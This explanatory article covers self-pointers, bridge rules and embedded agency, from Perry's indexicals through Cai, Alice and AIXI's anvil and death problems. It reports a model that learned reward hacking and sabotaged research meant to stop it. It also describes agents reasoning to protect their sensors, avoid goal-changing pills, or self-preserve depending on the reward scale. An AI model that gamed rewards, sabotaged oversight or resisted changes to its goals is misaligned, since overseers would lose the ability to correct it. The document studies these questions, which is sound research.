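# Hard-coded self-pointers and designated hardware in artificial agents

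## Why does an artificial agent need to be told which object it is?

An artificial agent is a machine or program that takes in data, makes predictions and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Many agents rely on a world-model, an internal description of the world that the agent uses to predict what it will observe and what its actions will do. A physical agent is also part of that world. A robot takes up floor space, and its computer draws current and gives off heat. A complete enough world-model will therefore contain an entry for the agent itself, and the design must include a self-pointer, which distinguishes that entry from all the others. A self-pointer can pick out the whole agent or one part of it, such as a camera, a motor or the memory location that holds its reward.

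The simplest way to supply a self-pointer is to hard-code it, which means that the designers set it and no evidence the agent gathers can change it. Designated hardware is the machine or component that the designers stipulate to be the agent, or part of it. Engineers routinely hard-code such designations without giving the practice a name. For example, a configuration file might assign port 3 to the left wheel, and the control software never checks whether the assignment is correct.

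### Two robots and one map

Suppose a warehouse runs two identical robots, and the program in each one holds a perfect map of the building. The map shows one robot in aisle 4 with a parcel just ahead of it, and the other in aisle 9 with a wall just ahead of it. When one of the programs has to choose between driving forward and staying put, the right choice depends on which robot its motor commands will move. The map doesn't show this, and adding detail wouldn't help. Even with serial numbers and the position of every screw, the map would only show that unit 0417 is in aisle 4 and unit 0418 is in aisle 9, and the program would still have no information about which unit it controls.

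In most warehouses, a program could find out which robot it controls by turning a wheel slightly and watching which robot moves. But to interpret the result, it already needs a smaller piece of the same kind of information. It must treat one stream of numbers as outgoing commands and another as incoming camera pictures, and it must have some way of matching those pictures to the map. Without some link between data and map, the result would not be evidence for anything.

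Philosophers have described this gap in humans. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, John Perry (1979) recalls following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. He believed all along, correctly, that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped only when he realized that he was that shopper. Words such as "I", "here" and "now" are indexicals, meaning that what they refer to depends on who uses them, where and when. Perry argues that the "I" in "I am making a mess" is essential because the belief no longer explains why he stopped if any other description of him replaces it. "John Perry is making a mess" explains it only if he also believes "I am John Perry", which again contains "I".

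In a variant with a mirror, Perry imagines seeing his own reflection, mistaking it for another shopper, and thinking "he is making a mess". The thought is true and is about Perry, but it would make him push the cart faster.

Perry's example of the lost campers is the closest to the warehouse case. Two of the campers trust the same guidebook, much as the robots share a map. They would mark exactly the same sentences in it as true, but they disagree about where they are. Perry calls such beliefs locating beliefs, which are beliefs about where one is, when it is and who one is.

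Perry's solution separates what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. Shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are all in the same kind of state, and each will look into their own cart, but each believes something about a different person. Similarly, two robots can run the same code with the same values in memory and still drive different bodies, because their computers are wired to different motors. Philosophers still dispute whether indexicals are essential in Perry's sense, and Perry (2022) returned to the question in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, written for a journal issue on the subject. An engineer doesn't have to settle that dispute, because a robot needs some link between its map and its motors, even if only a cable, whether or not that link must involve a special kind of thought.

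### Cai and the nine tiles

The warehouse example leaves out one difficulty, because the agent is given a finished map. An agent that builds its own map from raw data has to work out, at the same time, what the world is like and how its data relate to it. Rob Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013) introduces a toy agent called Cai that is simple enough to work through by hand.

Cai receives a stream of colors (cyan, yellow and magenta) and has to predict what comes next. So far it has received four groups of four: CYYM, CYYY, CYCM, CYYY. Cai starts from the assumption that it lives in a cellular automaton, a grid of tiles whose states change in steps according to fixed local laws. The grid measures three tiles by three, each tile is white, black or gray, and a tile can directly affect only the tiles above, below, left and right of it. Cai also takes itself to be the black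 tile in the center. That is its self-pointer: of the nine tiles in the world-model, one carries the mark. It follows that Cai can sense only four neighbors, and it conjectures that the four colors in each group report on them in the order south, west, north, east. (Bensinger warns that talk of what Cai "believes" is shorthand. Cai weights predictions and selects actions as though it believed these things.)

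Hypothesis A has the simplest possible mapping from tiles to colors, but it requires complicated physics. Black tiles produce cyan, white tiles yellow and gray tiles magenta, whatever the direction. The northern tile, third in each group, produced yellow, yellow, cyan and then yellow again, so under Hypothesis A it turned from white to black and back. The grid needs laws that produce this change. Neighboring gray and white tiles exchange shades, except that a white tile between a white one and a gray one turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white tile. Without that last exception, Cai's own tile would change color.

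Under Hypothesis B, the only change is that neighboring gray and white tiles exchange shades, which is the first half of the first law. The rule for perceiving colors becomes more complicated, because a gray tile to the north, and only to the north, produces cyan as if it were black. On this account, the northern tile turned gray, not black, and Cai's northern sense produced the wrong color.

| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
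|---|---|---|
| Tiles and colors | black–cyan, white–yellow, gray–magenta | the same, except that a gray tile to the north gives cyan |
| Laws of the grid | two laws, each with an exception | one law, no exceptions |
| Top row now | white, white, gray | gray, white, gray |
| Middle row now | white, Cai, white | white, Cai, white |
| Bottom row now | all black | all black |
| Next four colors | CYCM | CMCM |

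Both hypotheses fit all sixteen colors that Cai has received. Running each set of laws forward one step gives different predictions for the next western reading, yellow under A and magenta under B.

Waiting for more observations won't necessarily let Cai choose between A and B. If the reading comes back yellow, a defender of the simple physics can add one more quirk to Cai's senses, namely that gray tiles to the west look white. The patched version of B then fits everything so far and predicts the same colors as A from that point on, because both alternate between CYCM and CYYY. Cai can choose between them only by preferring one kind of simplicity over another.

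The links between tiles and colors are bridge rules. A bridge rule connects states of the modeled physical world to the agent's own data, as in "this tile is black when I see cyan". The rule is a bridge hypothesis if the agent treats it as a probabilistic belief that evidence can strengthen or weaken, and A and B each contain one. It is a bridge axiom if the agent treats it as certain and fixed. *Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014) gives a minimal example of an axiom with another toy agent, Alice, who exchanges bits with her environment. Her axiom is that a 0 written by the environment is a 0 on her input tape and a 1 is a 1, and nothing she observes can count against it.

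Bridge rules can cover more than sensory input. They can also link a decision to the movement of an arm, and the warehouse robot lacks a rule of this kind linking its commands to unit 0417. Other bridge rules can link the agent's data to its own hardware. In Bensinger's example, an internal reading of how much memory is in use is evidence that the universe contains a copy of the agent with at least that much memory.

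Bensinger thinks Cai would need bridge hypotheses even if it described the tiles as cyan, yellow and magenta. Cai's model includes corner tiles that it never senses, and a cyan tile in the model is a different sort of item from a cyan patch in the data, even if one word covers both. His follow-up, *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (2014), describes what happens when a designer removes each piece. Without incoming data, Cai's pictures of the world never change. Without hypotheses, it senses colors but forms no expectations from them. With both but no bridge between them, it collects data and discards them.

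So the agent still needs bridge rules, and someone has to decide how complex they may be. Bensinger points out that if the rules can be as complex as the agent likes, it can defend the view that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule linking each atom to some complex experience. If they must be extremely simple, the agent will conclude that the physical world consists of objects shaped just like its own mental states.

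Marcus Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, had come to a similar trade-off from the side of physics. Write out the binary numbers one after another, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on, as one endless string. Every finite sequence of bits turns up in it somewhere, so if a finite string can record the whole history of our universe, this one contains that record. As a theory it is useless, because saying where in the string we are takes as much information as writing out the record itself. Hutter's remedy is to judge a theory together with a description of the observer's place in it, which he calls observer localization. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) states the rule compactly. Among theories that account for the observations, choose the one that minimizes

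length(theory of everything) + length(observer localization).

In Cai's case, A has the longer first term and B has the longer second term. Which total is smaller depends on the language used to write the laws and the bridges, and the example doesn't settle which language to use.

### From AIXI to naturalized induction

This choice never arises in the best-known formal theories of ideal learning, Solomonoff induction and AIXI, which *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes. Solomonoff induction, introduced by Solomonoff in 1964, predicts a stream of data using every program that could have produced it. It gives a program of *n* bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ and discards programs as the data contradict them. AIXI, which Hutter proposed in 2000, adds actions and rewards. It evaluates every possible sequence of actions up to a fixed horizon and takes the first step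 of the one with the highest expected reward.

In both theories the agent stands outside the world it is learning about. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of AI safety, likens AIXI's environment to something built with a slot for the agent. Only sensory bits and action bits cross the boundary, as Bensinger puts it in *The Problem with AIXI* (2014). Hutter himself now describes the design similarly. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he and Wyeth call AIXI a Cartesian dualist and mention the common comparison with a person playing a video game. The player doesn't need the screen to show where they are sitting, because their body isn't in the game. A real machine is part of the world it acts on, and an agent whose design leaves this out will misjudge what can happen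 to its own body.

Work on putting the agent back into its own world-model developed between 2013 and 2015. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote about the problem in a series of Facebook posts, and Bensinger turned them into the essays that feature Cai and Alice. They named the problem naturalized induction. *Naturalized Induction* (Bensinger, 2020) defines it as the task of building an algorithm that predicts accurately from data while treating itself, its data and its hypotheses as reducible to the physical things it posits.

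In a report MIRI released in January 2015, Soares asked what it would take to state this problem as exactly as Solomonoff had stated his, and found three things missing. The first was a scoring rule for an agent whose environment can change its internals. The second was a measure of simplicity over "possible realities". The third was the set of possible worlds in which to test the agent, which is the self-pointer question in mathematical form. Presumably the set should include only worlds that contain the agent, since almost all programs do not embed any given algorithm, but attempts to define "embed" had not gone well.

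Shrinking Solomonoff's method to a realistic size does not help either. Soares imagines a predictor that considers only worlds that take at most *t* steps of computation per turn. Checking them all takes the predictor more than *t* steps per turn, so the world that runs the predictor also takes more than *t* steps. The predictor therefore assigns zero probability to the world it is in.

The problem is still open. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published one ambitious proposal, infra-Bayesian physicalism, in late 2021, and Kosoy explains how it bears on naturalized induction in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an AXRP podcast interview. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) starts from a closely related defect in AIXI, which considers only environments simpler in kind than itself, so its hypotheses exclude any world that contains a second AIXI. Wyeth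 and Hutter think highly of a version of AIXI that repairs this defect, but they concede that it still assumes unlimited computing power.

Stipulating which hardware belongs to the agent looks easy by comparison. The person who wired the warehouse robot knows which cable runs to which wheel and can write that down in one line. This requires no prior over bridge rules and no way to weigh simple physics against simple bridges, and the program can't conclude that it is the other robot. Bensinger himself calls bridge hypotheses "extremely awkward", and worries that a scheme for weighing them might suit one kind of mind and then fail when the same mind expands onto new hardware. He objects to bridge axioms because the designers are not infinitely sure how an agent's data arise from physics, and preventing the agent from doubting the axiom does not make them any surer. That objection is serious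 for a system that may come to understand physics better than its designers, but most engineers would accept an axiom about the left wheel of a warehouse robot.

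## What exactly can a designer fix in advance?

Designers can fix at least four things about an agent's place in the world: a symbol it uses for itself, its input and output channels, which machine it is, and the location of its reward. Fixing one of them can leave the others open. For example, an engineer who assigns port 3 to the left wheel gives the control program a route to a motor, but that assignment doesn't identify the robot on the warehouse map.

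### Four stipulations

Suppose a robot stores facts as short statements such as battery_low(R7), and its designers reserve the symbol R7 for the robot itself. Readings from its battery gauge go into memory under R7, and a plan to charge R7 makes the robot drive to the charger. The robot never has to work out whose battery is low. This works only while the gauge stays connected to the robot's own battery. If a technician connects it to another robot's battery, the robot will head for the charger whenever that battery runs low, and nothing in its records will look wrong.

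The designers can also fix the channels, which are the input and output lines that the design treats as the only way the world and the agent can affect each other. Because the design lists the sensor and command lines, the agent doesn't have to work out which numbers are sensor readings or whether anything else can affect it. The list is accurate only if nothing gets in or out by another route, but a real computer warms the room and can lose power. The warehouse robot's port assignment is a weaker and safer stipulation because it names one line without claiming that there are no others.

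A designer can designate an agent's hardware by marking an entry in its world-model, such as the computer in unit 0417, as the agent itself. The agent then doesn't have to turn a wheel and see which robot moves to identify its own body, and can immediately reason about its own weight, heat and repairs. The designation stays correct as long as that computer runs the agent's program and controls the motors of unit 0417. The world-model must also keep an entry for that computer, which may be lost if the agent revises its ideas about what the world consists of.

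The remaining stipulation is the reward register, the memory location whose contents the agent receives as reward. Once the design names it, the agent doesn't have to infer what its designers wanted, because a higher number in the register is better by definition. The designers are assuming that the number rises only when the task goes well. In slides for a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx concludes that if the signal itself is the reward, the best possible life consists of pressing a button that raises it. An agent could think of its reward in other ways. In an online comment, the AI safety researcher Alex Meinke imagines a model considering what the grader wants, or what will update its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), rather than what number a particular memory location holds.

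### Three readings of "register 0x10"

Even a complete design document can be ambiguous about what it designates. Suppose it contains the line "the reward is in register 0x10". (0x10 is the number 16 in the notation programmers use for memory addresses.)

Under absolute reference, the phrase refers to one particular physical object, whoever uses the phrase. Here that object is the cell at position 0x10 on the memory chip with serial number 88213. Under relative reference, the phrase refers to whatever stands in a given relation to the computation using it, so the reward is in whichever cell this process reaches when it reads address 0x10. Under program reference, it refers to every process that runs a given program, so the reward is the variable that the program keeps at 0x10 in any run.

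When the robot leaves the factory, it has one chip, one process and one run, so all three readings refer to the same cell. No test on the robot at that point would reveal which reading the designers meant. The readings stop referring to the same cell only when something changes.

| | Absolute | Relative | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot as delivered | the cell on chip 88213 | the cell on chip 88213 | the cell on chip 88213 |
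| A technician fits a new memory chip | the cell on the old chip, now in a drawer | the cell on the new chip | the cell on the new chip |
| Unit 0418 starts the same program | the cell on chip 88213 only | for each robot, its own cell | the cells in both robots |

Ordinary software refers to hardware relatively. Most operating systems give each process its own numbering of memory and translate each number into a physical location, so two processes can read the same address and reach different cells. The system can also move the contents to another cell between two reads without affecting the program. To refer to hardware absolutely, the program would need an extra step, such as checking the chip's serial number, and someone would have to decide what it should do if the check fails. So when an engineer thinks of a design as naming a particular piece of hardware, the design usually refers to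 whatever hardware is connected.

The same distinction came up in a discussion about people. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Wei Dai lists three ways to design a selfish agent. It can value what arrives on its own input channel, as AIXI does. It can have goals about the world that include a detailed description of itself. Or it can start by caring about everyone and, at each observation, stop caring about anyone who hasn't made the same one. Dai rules out the built-in description for humans, since nobody is born with one. A commenter replies that a brain needs only a pointer, and compares it to a file offset, a number that marks a position in stored data. The number leads to the wrong data on a computer with different files, but it still works if someone moves the whole computer to another room.

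With program reference, designers also have to decide how to combine results across runs. If ten runs are going at once, there are ten numbers, and the agent could care about the total, the average or something else. When a model's goals come from training, designers may not get to make this choice. Meinke distinguishes a model that values reward within its current run from one that also values reward for other instances of itself. He cites a model that had learned reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task) and then sabotaged research meant to prevent it. He interprets the sabotage as an attempt to make reward easier for its future instances to get, and calls this mild evidence for the broader goal. He also expects training to push toward the broader goal when it has an agent hand subtasks to other instances of itself. But he finds it plausible that training with several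 agents favors the narrower goal.

### Why a description is not enough

The obvious way for an absolute pointer to identify its object is by description. In *So You Think You Exist?*, Ismael and Pollock (2006) imagine a robot whose goals concern "the first type 17 robot constructed". If that description is certain to fit the robot in any situation it is likely to meet, and the robot knows how to achieve such goals, it can plan and act without a symbol for "I".

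Some agents need even less. A chess program represents only one board and one game, so "the board" is enough to identify the board, and the program has no use for "here". A robot that carries its own camera needs more. The camera gives locations relative to the robot, such as two meters ahead and slightly to the left. The robot can't define those locations by reference to known objects, because it has to locate what it sees before it can form any beliefs about objects. Ismael and Pollock conclude that "here", "ahead" and "up" have to be primitive, meaning that the design supplies them and the robot doesn't define them in other terms.

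In a narrow and familiar environment, the designers could replace "here" with a description of the robot's body. But the robot would have to place everything it sees relative to that body, automatically and from the start. It couldn't first search the picture for an object that fits the description, because it can't make sense of the picture until it has placed what is in it. The description therefore works as a label, and the robot doesn't use its content.

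The design is also brittle. Suppose the description is "the red robot with six wheels", and somebody repaints the robot. If the robot discovers that nothing in the building fits the description anymore, it loses its grounds for every judgment of the form "there is a wall in front of the red robot with six wheels". It has no other judgments about its surroundings to fall back on.

Ismael and Pollock think no description can safely pick out a general-purpose agent, so the agent needs a designator without descriptive content. In their example, a deluded man's beliefs about himself are all true of Elvis Presley, but he still refers to himself when he says "I".

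Ismael and Pollock have a separate argument, based on action. An agent that plans to recharge has to know what it can do, and it learns this mostly from what it has done before. So it must tell its own actions apart from things that merely happen to it, such as someone bumping its arm. Ismael and Pollock see no alternative to a component that reports what the agent is trying to do, with the "I" already in the report. No set of purely descriptive beliefs entails a belief about "I", so if the agent is to have any such beliefs, some of them must start out in that form.

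Designers have to supply a reserved symbol and programs that handle it correctly. The symbol works whether or not it refers to anything. Ismael and Pollock develop this into an argument that there are no selves, a position they call nolipsism. They stop short of endorsing it, because nobody can rationally conclude "I do not exist".

### A name wired to the wheels

In *The roots of self-awareness*, Anderson and Perlis retell Perry's supermarket story with robots. A robot called JP-B4 is leaking oil. It sees oil on the floor and stores the belief that some robot is leaking. To respond sensibly, it has to conclude that it is the leaking robot and take itself, rather than its colleague KQ-C5, to the repair shop.

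Giving a robot the word "I" doesn't by itself enable it to act on beliefs about itself. Suppose JP-B4's repair routine takes a robot's name, finds that robot and tows it to the shop. If JP-B4 stores "I am leaking oil", the routine looks for a robot named "I" and most likely reports that it can't find one. But if the designer adds a line that makes JP-B4 drive to the shop whenever the name is "JP-B4", the belief "JP-B4 is leaking oil" will send it there. The ordinary name then functions as "I" only because of how the routine uses it.

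Anderson and Perlis turn this into a definition. The token "JP-B4" is a self-representation for the robot JP-B4 if it meets three conditions:

1. JP-B4 represents with the token.
2. The token is a representation of JP-B4.
3. If JP-B4 takes an action under a description that has the token as its direct object, the action is in fact directed at JP-B4.

The third condition matters most. For Perry, "the only bearded philosopher in the market" meets the first two but fails the third as long as he doesn't know that the description fits him.

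The robot also needs a way to get the right information stored under the token "JP-B4". Some sensors can only measure the robot itself. A joint-angle sensor in JP-B4's elbow measures only that elbow, so the designers can have its readings stored under "JP-B4" automatically. Cameras show many objects, so they need a further rule. If the designers put the robot at the origin of the coordinates it uses for vision, one object in view will always contain the origin, and whatever the robot sees in that object is stored under "JP-B4" too. Anderson and Perlis admit that if the camera can swivel, the robot needs joint sensors to track where the camera is pointing, and that parts of the body may never come into view.

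They call this arrangement self-stipulation. The robot's wiring stores certain information under a certain token, and would keep doing so even if the robot came to believe the information was about something else. The robot doesn't identify itself by checking evidence against criteria.

Anderson and Perlis think people work in much the same way. They ask the reader to imagine waking up with the memories of a 300-pound football player in the body of a 120-pound woman. If self-identification depended on a stored description, someone who woke up like this and felt hungry would go looking for the football player to feed him. They also cite an experiment in which people saw a feather touch a rubber arm while another feather touched their own hidden arm. The subjects mistakenly felt the touch in the rubber arm, but each still felt it as a touch on their own arm.

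The wiring can also fail. Anderson and Perlis describe a team of rescue robots that share all their perceptions. A train is rushing toward one robot, JP-B4, while another, KQ-C5, has to keep still to avoid a tiger. If the robots don't record which perceptions belong to which robot, JP-B4 may keep still because of a tiger that is nowhere near it and be crushed by the train.

### Is some hard-coding unavoidable?

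Together, these arguments make a good case that an agent needs a starting point before evidence can help it, as the wheel test in the warehouse did. If the agent had to infer that starting point too, it would need further data that it already treated as its own. The regress therefore has to stop at a part of the architecture that didn't come from observation.

Two small rules are enough to stop it, though, one for storing incoming data and one for carrying out commands. Both can use relative references, such as "this stream of numbers" and "whichever motors are at the other end of the cable". Neither argument requires a designer to name a machine, list every channel or put the reward at a fixed address.

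One of Ismael and Pollock's own examples shows how much an agent can learn. They imagine an agent whose electronics sit in a box on the ceiling of a room. It sees through cameras in the corners and works with robot hands that ride around on small electric carts. If it can sense its hand movements from the inside as well as see them, it can match the two and infer which hands are its own without being told. It can then learn that backing them up to a wall socket relieves its "hunger".

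The case for full hard-coding, in which designers set the rules and nothing can revise them, is weaker still. Designers don't have to write the rules if training can produce them, and the agent can correct one rule while still relying on others. Anderson and Perlis mention that if a limb doesn't appear where the joint sensors place it, the mismatch may indicate a problem, and that vision and joint sensing can calibrate each other. An agent could presumably use such a mismatch to stop storing a faulty sensor's readings under its own name, so the designers would have fixed only a starting point.

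Ismael and Pollock also assume, without argument, that a humanlike agent thinks by manipulating symbols. Whether anything inside a neural network functions as a reserved symbol is a separate, empirical question.

### Which object does the symbol name?

An agent can have a token wired to its motors and still not know which object in its world-model the token stands for. In the repair routine, the line for "JP-B4" issues a drive command that turns the wheels. Except for navigation, the routine never has to look up JP-B4 among the robots on a map, so the command would reach the same wheels even if the map showed two identical leaking robots.

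The definition doesn't close this gap, because it assumes the answer. The second condition requires the token to represent JP-B4, which Anderson and Perlis grant for the sake of argument. The third depends on which object the actions affect. An engineer watching from outside can check that, but the robot can check it only if it already knows which of the objects it sees is JP-B4.

The token's function doesn't determine what the token refers to either. Ismael and Pollock compare "I" to the moving pointer on the screen of a GPS receiver. The pointer could stand for itself, the receiver or the receiver's location. The receiver works equally well on any of these readings, so its users can choose one by convention or leave the question open.

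The question is harder to dismiss for the ceiling agent, whose "I" might refer to the hands, the box of electronics, or both. If the box counts because the agent can't run without it, the city power plant seems to count too. The hands are a doubtful candidate if a maintenance crew replaces them every night, because the agent remembers making plans and carrying them out over several days with different hands. A designer who wants the agent to protect "itself" would have to decide what that includes, because the wiring wouldn't determine it.

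The rule about the origin of the visual coordinates is a bridge rule that attaches the token to an object in the scene, and whether it picks the right object depends on the shape of the body. Ismael and Pollock imagine a creature with eyes on long stalks, whose visual field centers on a point three feet in front of its head. If a robot were built that way, with the origin of its coordinates at that point, it would store nothing under its own name when the point was empty, and would store a cat if one walked through it. The designers could correct for the stalks by moving the origin, but only if they already knew the layout of the body, which the rule was supposed to provide.

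An experiment with current systems shows a similar gap. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026) put eight vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text, in control of a simulated body. Each model received the view from its own camera and could move forward or back, turn, or finish. Its channels were therefore fixed, but it couldn't see the color of its own body. The room contained colored cubes and an unlabeled mirror, and the model had to go to the cube that matched its body.

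Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right cube in about 90 percent of runs and Qwen 3.6 Plus in 71 percent, while Ministral 3 14B managed less than 10 percent. Gemma4 26B had the mirror in view before its decision in every run but was right in only 57 percent, so failing to look was not the main problem. The weaker models frequently mistook their reflection for another agent. What the models wrote about themselves was also unreliable. In 62 percent of its runs, Sonnet 4.6 named a color for its own body before it had seen the mirror.

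The margins of error reach 11 percentage points, and knowing a body's color is a small part of knowing which body is one's own. Weaker vision or navigation may also explain some of the spread between models. Differences in channels can't explain the spread, because every model had the same camera view and controls.

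## What does an agent with fixed input and output channels get wrong about its own body?

An agent with fixed channels can't form a hypothesis in which the world affects its computations, or its computations affect the world, except through those channels. It can learn that anvils crush computers, but none of its hypotheses imply that crushing its own computer would stop its calculations. Theorists call such an agent Cartesian, after René Descartes, who held that the mind acts on the body but can exist without it. Researchers disagree about how much harm it does to assume fixed channels, and some of the best replies to the criticism come from people who work on AIXI.

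### Alice and Everett

Bensinger illustrates the problem with Alice, the toy agent with the bridge axiom, and Everett, who represents the rest of her world. Both are Turing machines, idealized computers that read and write symbols on tapes according to fixed rules. Each has an input tape, an output tape and a work tape for calculations. When Everett writes a bit on his output tape, it also appears on Alice's input tape, and her output reaches him the same way. They take turns, and nothing else passes between them.

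Suppose Alice's work tape holds four hypotheses: Everett always writes 0, always writes 1, copies her last bit, or writes its opposite. She gives each a probability of 25 percent. She then writes 1, and Everett answers with 1. This rules out "always 0" and "opposite" and leaves the other two at 50 percent each. If Alice's program picks whatever output is most likely to get a 1 in reply, she will now write 1 forever. Both remaining hypotheses predict that Everett will answer a 1 with a 1, so she gains nothing by finding out which is true.

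With a longer list of hypotheses, Alice could handle more kinds of Everett, and AIXI's list includes every computable hypothesis. But each hypothesis is a rule for which bits Everett sends back, so none describes him smashing Alice's machine or changing a probability on her work tape. If he changed one, she would go on calculating from the altered number. Bensinger concludes that a real system built like Alice would assume that its environment can't affect it without its noticing at once, can't edit its program and can't force it to halt. People, by contrast, can easily imagine a pill that erases their memories.

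The bridge axiom connects Everett's output to Alice's input but leaves out her work tape and her program. Letting her doubt the axiom a little wouldn't be enough, because even if she came to suspect that some 0s arrive as 1s, she would still be thinking only about messages.

Bensinger wants an agent to keep its data separate from its picture of the world, as Alice does. He recalls TALE-SPIN, a story-writing program from 1976 that made too few distinctions of this kind. It treated gravity as a character that moves things, so when an ant fell into a river, gravity had to be in the river too, and gravity drowned because it had no friends to rescue it. But Bensinger also wants the agent to be able to suppose that a particular piece of hardware produces its data.

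He illustrates the benefit with a version of Cai that has a sensor on its left side, a motor on its right, and the goal of turning tiles gray. If Cai can link its perceptions to the sensor, it can work out that a broken sensor would make its actions less well informed, which would mean fewer gray tiles. It will then protect the sensor without being told to. For the same reason, it will avoid a pill that would change its goals. The designers of a Cartesian agent have to anticipate each of these dangers.

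For many systems, though, the Cartesian assumption does no harm. Soares cites a working approximation of AIXI that Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2011. It learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a partly hidden version of Pac-Man by playing them. No move in Pac-Man can damage the computer that runs the learner, so it is correct to treat the learner's input and output channels as fixed. The assumption causes problems when the agent can act on the world that contains its own hardware.

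### The anvil

Yudkowsky calls the best-known example the anvil problem. A robot that runs AIXI drops an anvil on its own head to learn what will happen. This is reasonable by the robot's own standards, because its hypotheses predict observations and rewards for every action, including this one, and some of them may predict something good.

*The Problem with AIXI* is a dialogue in which Bensinger argues for his and Yudkowsky's view against Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Xia asks what AIXI would expect to experience after the anvil lands. Bensinger isn't certain, but says that if AIXI has spent its whole life in a laboratory, it will probably expect to see more of the laboratory. If it has learned about its camera, it might expect a clearer view with the lens out of the way.

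One of three AIXI specialists who commented anonymously on Bensinger's essays replied that no learning agent, human or artificial, knows that dropping an anvil on itself is bad until it has learned something about anvils. He also saw no real difference between an end to all observations and an endless black picture with a fixed low reward, which AIXI can predict. A commenter on Bensinger's essay said that reinforcement learning researchers already know this problem as learning in a non-ergodic environment, roughly one in which some mistakes can't be undone. The early AIXI papers mention the problem and then assume it away. The commenter doubts that it has a general solution, because the agent needs either prior knowledge of the danger or a supervisor.

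Bensinger replies that someone who has never been hit by an anvil can see what anvils do to other people, and to mice, and draw conclusions about himself because he is the same sort of thing. AIXI can learn just as much about what anvils do to brains, but it has no reason to apply this to itself, because none of its hypotheses contains AIXI. AIXItl, a version that a big enough computer could run because it considers only programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps per turn, has the same problem. Bensinger argues that if two identical AIXItl robots met, neither could draw direct conclusions about its own computations from the other's.

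Any inexperienced agent can make irreversible mistakes, and replacing AIXI with something less Cartesian wouldn't change that. But this doesn't answer Bensinger's point, which is about experienced agents. A person who has watched anvils fall on a hundred heads will not drop one on their own, while AIXI could watch the same accidents and still treat its own case as a separate question.

The commenter also pointed out that humans start out as intuitive dualists but later revise this view. Even people who believe in immaterial souls expect drugs and head injuries to affect their thinking. Bensinger's dialogue also answers this objection, noting that some of those people think damage to part of the brain impairs the mind but destroying the whole brain frees the mind.

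### Death as missing probability

AIXI can represent its own death in at least one sense, so Bensinger goes too far when he says it can't do so at all. Its hypotheses include programs that print output for a while and then run forever without printing anything more, so the probabilities it assigns to the possible next percepts (each an observation and a reward) can add up to less than 1. Such an incomplete probability distribution is called a semimeasure. Wyeth and Hutter interpret the missing probability as the chance that the interaction ends.

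In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of how likely it is to die. A dead agent receives no percepts and therefore no rewards, which AIXI's formula for expected reward counts as zero from then on. Whether zero is good or bad depends on the reward scale the designers chose.

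Suppose an agent has ten steps left and must choose between staying put and jumping off a ledge. If it stays, it will certainly survive and collect a reward of 0.3 per step, or 3 in total. If it jumps, its probabilities for the next percept add up to only 0.2, so it has an 80 percent chance of dying at once. If it survives the jump, it will collect 0.9 per step, or 9 in total. Jumping is therefore worth 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, so the agent stays.

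If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, the scale runs from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1. Staying then brings −0.7 per step, or −7 in total. Surviving the jump brings −0.1 per step, or −1 in total, and dying still brings 0. Jumping is worth 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 0 = −0.2, which is more than −7, so the agent jumps.

| | Stay | Jump | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards from 0 to 1 | 3 | 1.8 | stay |
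| Rewards from −1 to 0, death as missing probability | −7 | −0.2 | jump |
| Rewards from −1 to 0, death as a black picture with the lowest reward | −7 | −8.2 | stay |

Subtracting a constant from every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choice, because every option over the same number of steps loses the same amount. The last row shows this for an agent that expects a black picture after the jump. Each step of blackness now brings −1, so jumping is worth 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × (−10) = −8.2, and the agent still stays. The missing probability has no reward attached to it, so the subtraction doesn't affect it. AIXI therefore doesn't treat death and an endless black picture as interchangeable, contrary to what the anonymous specialist suggested. Martin, Everitt and Hutter conclude that shifting the reward scale can turn an agent from determined self-preservation to suicide.

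They also prove that the agent becomes more confident of surviving the longer it survives, because each new percept is evidence against the programs that would have stopped producing percepts by then. An agent that survives near cliffs for years by luck will therefore learn that it tends not to die.

AIXI can represent death, but it also needs a reason to expect death from anvils in particular. In Bensinger's dialogue, Xia proposes adding programs that halt, or a special DEATH symbol after which nothing else can appear. Bensinger answers that a program that reproduces the agent's past data and then stops is longer than one that reproduces the same data and continues. AIXI gives shorter programs more weight, and nothing in its past data favors the longer one. Xia points out that after 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a good predictor would expect 2 and then perhaps an endless run of zeros. Bensinger accepts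 this, but he doesn't think the data a robot collects on its way to a cliff will look like a countdown.

Neither side has proved its case. Bensinger's argument about program length is informal, and one AIXI researcher replied that a program that stops producing output could sometimes be the most plausible hypothesis. The other side interprets the missing probability as death, but that doesn't show that the probability will be large at the edge of a cliff and small in an empty room.

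### Can trainers teach it to be careful?

If AIXI can't work out that anvils are deadly to it, its trainers could make it behave as if it knew. Xia suggests lowering the reward a little whenever the robot starts to lift an anvil over its head, and raising the reward whenever the robot backs away from a volcano. The trainers could also make small, harmless changes to the robot's hardware, such as holding a magnet to a fuse so that the right arm slows down, until AIXI learned how its body works.

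Bensinger has several objections. Some dangers give no warning. A robot that cures diseases can stay away from cliffs, but one that rescues climbers has to work near the edge, where a single wrong step is fatal. The training also teaches the robot what its trainers think is deadly, and they may be wrong or notice a threat too late. Finally, the robot learns to avoid small, temporary punishments, which might not deter it if it suspects a large reward at the bottom of the cliff.

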